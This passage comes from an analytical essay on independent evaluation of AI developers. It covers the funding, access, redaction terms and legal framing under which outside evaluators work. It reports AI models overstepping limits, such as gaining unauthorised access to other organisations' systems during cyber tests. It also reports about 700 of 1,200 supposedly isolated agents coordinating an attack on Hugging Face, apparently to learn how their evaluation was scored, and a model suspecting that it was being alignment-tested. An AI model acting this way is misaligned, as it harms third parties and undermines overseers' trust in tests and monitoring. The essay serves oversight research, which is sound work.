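Anthropic also had Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, review the August report with access to internal documents. Mythos 5 described the report as mostly candid, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Few reviewers could be less separate from the developer, yet Mythos 5 made specific and unwelcome criticisms. It may still have missed something important, because Anthropic's training shaped it.

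Preparing material for an outside evaluator can sometimes expose a problem before the evaluator has assessed anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

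Anthropic discovered that its own set of transcripts was incomplete when it had to put together a full set for somebody else. METR had not criticised the search. Anthropic might have noticed anyway, but it had already announced its results.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. People could not have read so many transcripts, but the result depends on one of Anthropic's own models recognising misbehaviour by other models.

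The fourth incident also weakens part of METR's reasoning in March, when METR took comfort from the lack of major incidents since the release of Opus 4.6. The incident had already happened by then. METR's statement wasn't false, because it was about public use and the incident took place in a test. But for about seven months Anthropic did not know that an early version of the model had got into somebody else's systems, and nothing in METR's review suggests that METR knew either. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of a problem becoming known may have been closer to 25% than to 75%.

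Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was generous. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the company told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later retreated from this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled this better. The explanation was partly right, since the faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet while telling them that they were in a simulation. That still leaves open whether the models should have realised that the systems were real and stopped.

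In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August. METR's brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

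METR's inquiry uncovered far more facts than an outsider could have learned from a company's finished argument. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could no longer dismiss it as a minor anomaly. The inquiry is therefore a weaker test of whether outsiders resist explaining away bad results than a case in which only the developer knows about the result.

### Finding faults and judging the overall risk

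Outsiders have also tested safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a member of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new ones. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had done the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with a similar result. A year earlier, METR had published its recommendations on OpenAI's danger tests for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. A review of test methods comes closer to giving outsiders a say in which tests a developer runs, which a review of a finished report can't do.

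People who looked for faults found them both times, while the reviewers who judged the overall risk agreed with the developer all five times. This contrast proves little, because a search for weaknesses in complicated software will nearly always succeed, and many weaknesses make a catastrophe only slightly more likely. Still, both sides can usually check whether a particular weakness exists, whereas they have far more room to believe what they want when the claim is that a risk is "very low".

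A reviewer and a developer may also base their judgements of overall risk on the same assumptions. METR thought Anthropic's alignment assessment was less able to detect problems than Anthropic believed, but still accepted that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. Both organisations were also reassured by the models' limited abilities. If the tests consistently miss some kind of misbehaviour, both will be too optimistic, however independent they are.

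In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some methods of assessing alignment and never use them to improve its models, so that good results on those methods would be less likely to reflect training aimed at the test. Anthropic could do this alone, but its staff would be tempted to look at the reserved tests whenever a model did badly on them. An outside evaluator could write the tests and keep them secret.

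## The terms on which outside evaluators work with AI developers

An outside evaluator can write secret tests, but needs the developer's permission to run them on an unreleased model. Their agreement settles who picks the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, who approves the published report and who can end the work. An evaluator from a separate organisation can still depend on the developer for most of these things.

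### Money, access and tokens

METR accepts no money from AI companies. It says on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't take donations from employees of the leading developers, or donations made at their direction. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR must reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

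Developers give METR access to their models and "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt all of this work. In the earlier inequality, *B* was the value of the business an evaluator keeps by reporting favourably. METR has no fees to lose, but its *B* includes the tokens and access to the next model.

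The number of tokens an evaluator can use can also change a result, even if nobody is biased. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with too few tokens would therefore underestimate what a model can do.

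OpenAI warns evaluators about this error and advises them on how to get the best performance from its models. It also asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This gives OpenAI some influence over the method, but mostly in ways that raise scores and make a model look more dangerous. Motivated reasoning about safety would favor lower scores, although high scores also help advertise the model.

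### What companies could keep out of METR's reports

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to OpenAI's answers about key safety claims (METR, 2026). Under the agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, so readers could allow for it, but they couldn't know what METR would have written without it.

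METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to stop.

Each company gave METR its most capable internal model and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

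The developers could also redact confidential information about themselves before publication, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note.

A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. If five companies joined such a project and the one with the worst findings left, readers would see four fairly reassuring assessments and never learn about the fifth. A developer that commissions several honest evaluations and publishes only the most favorable one misleads readers in much the same way.

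METR was unusually open about how its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly because of that need, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, and it biases a report only if the writers keep flattering claims that are equally weak. Readers probably lose more when a report avoids comparing companies, since a company that looks less safe than its rivals has a reason to improve. But METR could disclose these compromises because it knew it was making them, whereas the forensic experts did not notice that they favoured their own side and so could not disclose it.

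The terms tightened again when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

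OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. A second visit to test the fixes would show whether the review had changed anything.

The researchers thus saw more of OpenAI's systems than METR had in the spring, but they had less freedom to describe what had been left out. Developers have a legitimate reason to attach tighter restrictions to greater access, since an evaluator who has read the code can do more damage by leaking it. CNA notes that AI companies fear evaluators will pass secrets to their rivals. But the same restriction would also help a company that wanted to hide a bad result, and readers can't tell which reason applied.

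### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements under which staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would become embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to internal material.

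Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, who reproduces the terms, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke attempts at subversion.
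- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything it learned from talking to employees, unless it can establish the point another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

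These terms are better than those of the July review, because redactions do less harm when readers know about them. They still leave room for dispute. OpenAI could sincerely regard embarrassing evidence as commercially sensitive, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has followed the rule "not simply because it is unfavourable", since that depends on its motives.

*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the access Apollo's researchers get. They can see relevant code and data, as well as training results with the reasoning and rewards behind them, and can question unfinished versions of models. But the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

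Under another agreement, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the review is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider review of monitoring, but not on its scope.

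Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check whether a trained model behaves as intended. The review may be useful despite being so short, because outsiders rarely have a say in which tests a developer runs. However, Transluce can't publicly disclose results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Goodfire examines what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust what OpenAI says about them.

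| Work | Usual source of the evaluators' money | What they could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Donors | Internal models, their reasoning and company information | Companies could redact but not veto |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Donors | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post |
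| METR and Redwood's review of monitoring, July–August 2026 | Donors | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose this |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Fees from the organisations it evaluates | Agreed models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can redact, and Apollo can explain the effect |

In all four cases, the evaluator needed the developer's agreement to start. No regulator assigned the evaluator, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline another evaluation.

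### The promise of employee-like access

Critics quickly compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with that employee.

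This last rule matters a great deal for motivated reasoning. A team that has convinced itself of a favourable reading will describe its evidence accurately as far as it knows, so documents and official contacts may reveal nothing wrong. A colleague who disagreed with the reading is much more likely to mention it. Boeing employees kept the simulator result from the regulator, and a requirement to alert the company first would have been unlikely to encourage them to disclose it.

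OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz points out that the firings, justified or not, could deter other staff from talking to assessors.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. Both men have a grievance against their former employer, but OpenAI's published terms support their main point.

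Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could study the largest training run in detail and never learn that managers had waived a requirement to stop it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and obtain statements about what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims being assessed.

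Ahmad's argument is reasonable up to a point, because testing one claim about one model doesn't require reading every message in a company. But it holds only if OpenAI and the assessor already know which claims and materials matter. An assessor limited to the claims in Anthropic's February report would have had no reason to look for the gap in the company's biological-weapons filters.

The scope was in dispute again by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's description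 a mischaracterisation. An OpenAI employee said that the "part" was the full training run of the company's next frontier model, according to the Arabic site Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

Both sides could be right. The full training run of a new flagship model produces an enormous amount of material, and is probably the most useful single thing to examine. But one of Apollo's four claims is about what models have done inside the company, and the records of one training run aren't enough to verify that.

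### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's work with METR gives some idea of what the company will allow. For the 11-week review of automated research, Anthropic gave METR deep access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

According to METR, an Anthropic employee initiated the three-week search for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, separately from METR's risk assessment. Access that begins with one helpful employee can be very good, but it could end when that person changes jobs.

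Anthropic's chief executive has since published a second essay on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes it as a five-part plan for legislation, together with steps the company has already taken towards it. A company can reverse voluntary steps like these without anyone else's agreement. Such promises are more informative once an evaluator has published something the company disliked and returned for the next assessment.

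### Better evidence and closer ties

Evaluators embedded at a developer can get evidence they could not get otherwise. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the risk from that use depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

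OpenAI's playbook describes a good example of what deeper access can add. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately answer badly when it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these trials it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% of the comparison trials. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the reassuring result.

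Evaluators' access also depends on how much time they have. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who are short of time may have to rely more on the developer's explanation of what happened.

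The drawback is that embedded evaluators get to know the people whose work they judge. The study of factory audits linked such familiarity with leniency, and the laboratory experiments gave weaker evidence of the same link, but neither study included anyone who had shared an office with the client for four months.

Embedded evaluators may also end up judging their own earlier work. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it is now assessing whether training encouraged subversion. Its experience should help it find problems, but if the methods it tested turn out to have failed, Apollo might have to explain why it missed this earlier. Goodfire will have a similar difficulty if it helps debug a model and later publishes findings about its behavior.

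The pilots also serve partly as trials for further work. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. METR is still negotiating the scope of its second review. Transluce and METR will therefore be reporting on OpenAI while it decides what they may see next. Agreeing on the next round in advance would remove much of the pressure this creates.

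Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI in December, within three weeks of announcing the pilot, which suggests that dependence on access doesn't always stop evaluators from criticising developers. However, complaining about access is easier than announcing that a model is dangerous, because the evidence is simple and the complaint protects Apollo's reputation if its results are inconclusive.

### Interests besides fees

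Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view from METR on payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, at least until the field has found something better. It reasons that evaluation will grow into a mature industry only if evaluators earn proper fees. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it won't take other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation must stay out of evaluating it.

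Those rules deal well with shares and bonuses, but less well with an evaluator's desire to win the next contract. That desire kept pollution auditors and New York's garages lenient. Apollo has few potential clients among frontier AI developers, so it could lose a lot of revenue by displeasing one of them. METR avoids that problem by relying on donors, but few evaluators could raise enough money to do the same.

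An evaluator may also be worth far more to a developer than the fee it charges. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence. Still, a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and banning outcome-based fees would not remove that reason.

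An evaluator's career plans can create a similar conflict of interest. The leading developers employ many of the people who know how to do this work, so an evaluator may hope to join the company she is assessing. Recusing people who own shares doesn't cover someone who plans to apply for a job there in six months. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period between working for a developer and working as an evaluator. This would help, but it would also make it harder to recruit evaluators who have trained large models.

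Some interests could push evaluators towards alarm. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and its donors presumably give because they think such mistakes are likely. A finding that AI poses little danger would weaken the case for donating again. Apollo promotes its own tool, Watcher, and lists monitoring among its main activities, so it may benefit commercially when companies worry about what their AI agents are doing.

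These interests don't cancel out the pressure to please developers. The same evaluator might exaggerate the general danger of AI, which attracts donors, while being lenient toward the company that gives her access. METR's decision not to invite comparisons between companies would fit that pattern, although its wish for wide participation explains the decision just as well.

### Conditions that evaluators have proposed

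The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's promise, sets out five conditions. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it.

Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

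The third condition is openness about methods, findings and access. Companies could redact material only to protect privacy, security, public safety, intellectual property or customers' sensitive information, and only for a limited time. Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board. Similar access might have let the engineers' objections to the Challenger launch reach people above the managers who considered the matter closed.

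The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Finally, evaluators should have as much access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's November agreements meet the condition about involving several organisations but fall well short on access. Rules that require Apollo to tell OpenAI about an unapproved contact are also hard to reconcile with private conversations. It is unclear whether Goodfire meets the condition on commercial ties, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

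The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as one way to turn such conditions into fixed terms, and METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early example of its adoption. Standard terms would help evaluators most when they negotiate, because an evaluator who asks for an unusual right risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor, and that risk would disappear if every competitor required the same right.

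Many of the signatories lead organisations that could gain work, money or influence if companies adopted their conditions. That is a reason to check the conditions, but the accounting, pollution and factory studies independently support several of them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from developers' own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them in public reports. Naming the claims beforehand has the same advantage as registering a medical trial. Better access improves the evidence, but Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions.

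Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that would show readers how evaluators' access differs. The levels run from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A reader could then see, for example, that "independently assessed" meant six weeks with selected materials. OpenAI's pilots would fall near the bottom of the scale because they are short and depend heavily on what the company provides.

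Payment is the least settled part of these proposals. The Forum wants funding that continues after a critical report, and Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. A common fund that developers had to pay into would let evaluators charge proper fees without depending on one client. Someone other than the developers would also have to assign the work, and the Gujarat trial does not show whether this arrangement would be enough without back-checks.

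### Legal requirements and the burden of proof

Legal rules so far require less independence than the Forum asks for. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside evaluators for catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have their riskiest models tested by independent outsiders, whom the companies themselves appoint. They don't have to do this for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

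OpenAI also presented its November agreements as support for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. OpenAI said the accord commits it to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. It claims to be meeting this commitment, and Mowshowitz finds the claim plausible. If it is true, a company can satisfy the accord without giving evaluators anything close to employee-like access.

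A weak requirement for outside assessment may be worse than none. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A developer could also present an inconclusive assessment as proof that outsiders had checked its models.

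Most of these arrangements also leave the burden of proof on the evaluator, so the developer may carry on unless she can show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence about them, but it is unclear what should happen when an assessment does neither.

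The answer affects how much access a developer will want to give. Suppose a model tries to subvert its developer in one of every 10,000 training episodes, and an assessor reads 5,000 episodes chosen at random. Even if she judges every one correctly, she has a 61% chance of finding no attempts. She would need about 30,000 episodes with no attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

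If a developer can go ahead unless an outside assessor finds a problem, it is better off letting her read 5,000 episodes than 30,000. If it must first show that problems occur in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, 5,000 clean episodes are not enough, and it has a strong reason to let her read the rest. The same assessor with the same contract would therefore get very different access under the two rules. Robert Lund faced the first kind of rule on the night before Challenger's launch.

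Nobody can prove that a model will never misbehave, so strictly requiring developers to prove safety would block safe models too. Developers would also press for a definition of proof that they could meet. A narrower rule would be easier to apply. The developer and the evaluator could agree beforehand what evidence each safety claim needs, and treat a claim as unsupported if the evaluator could not get that evidence.
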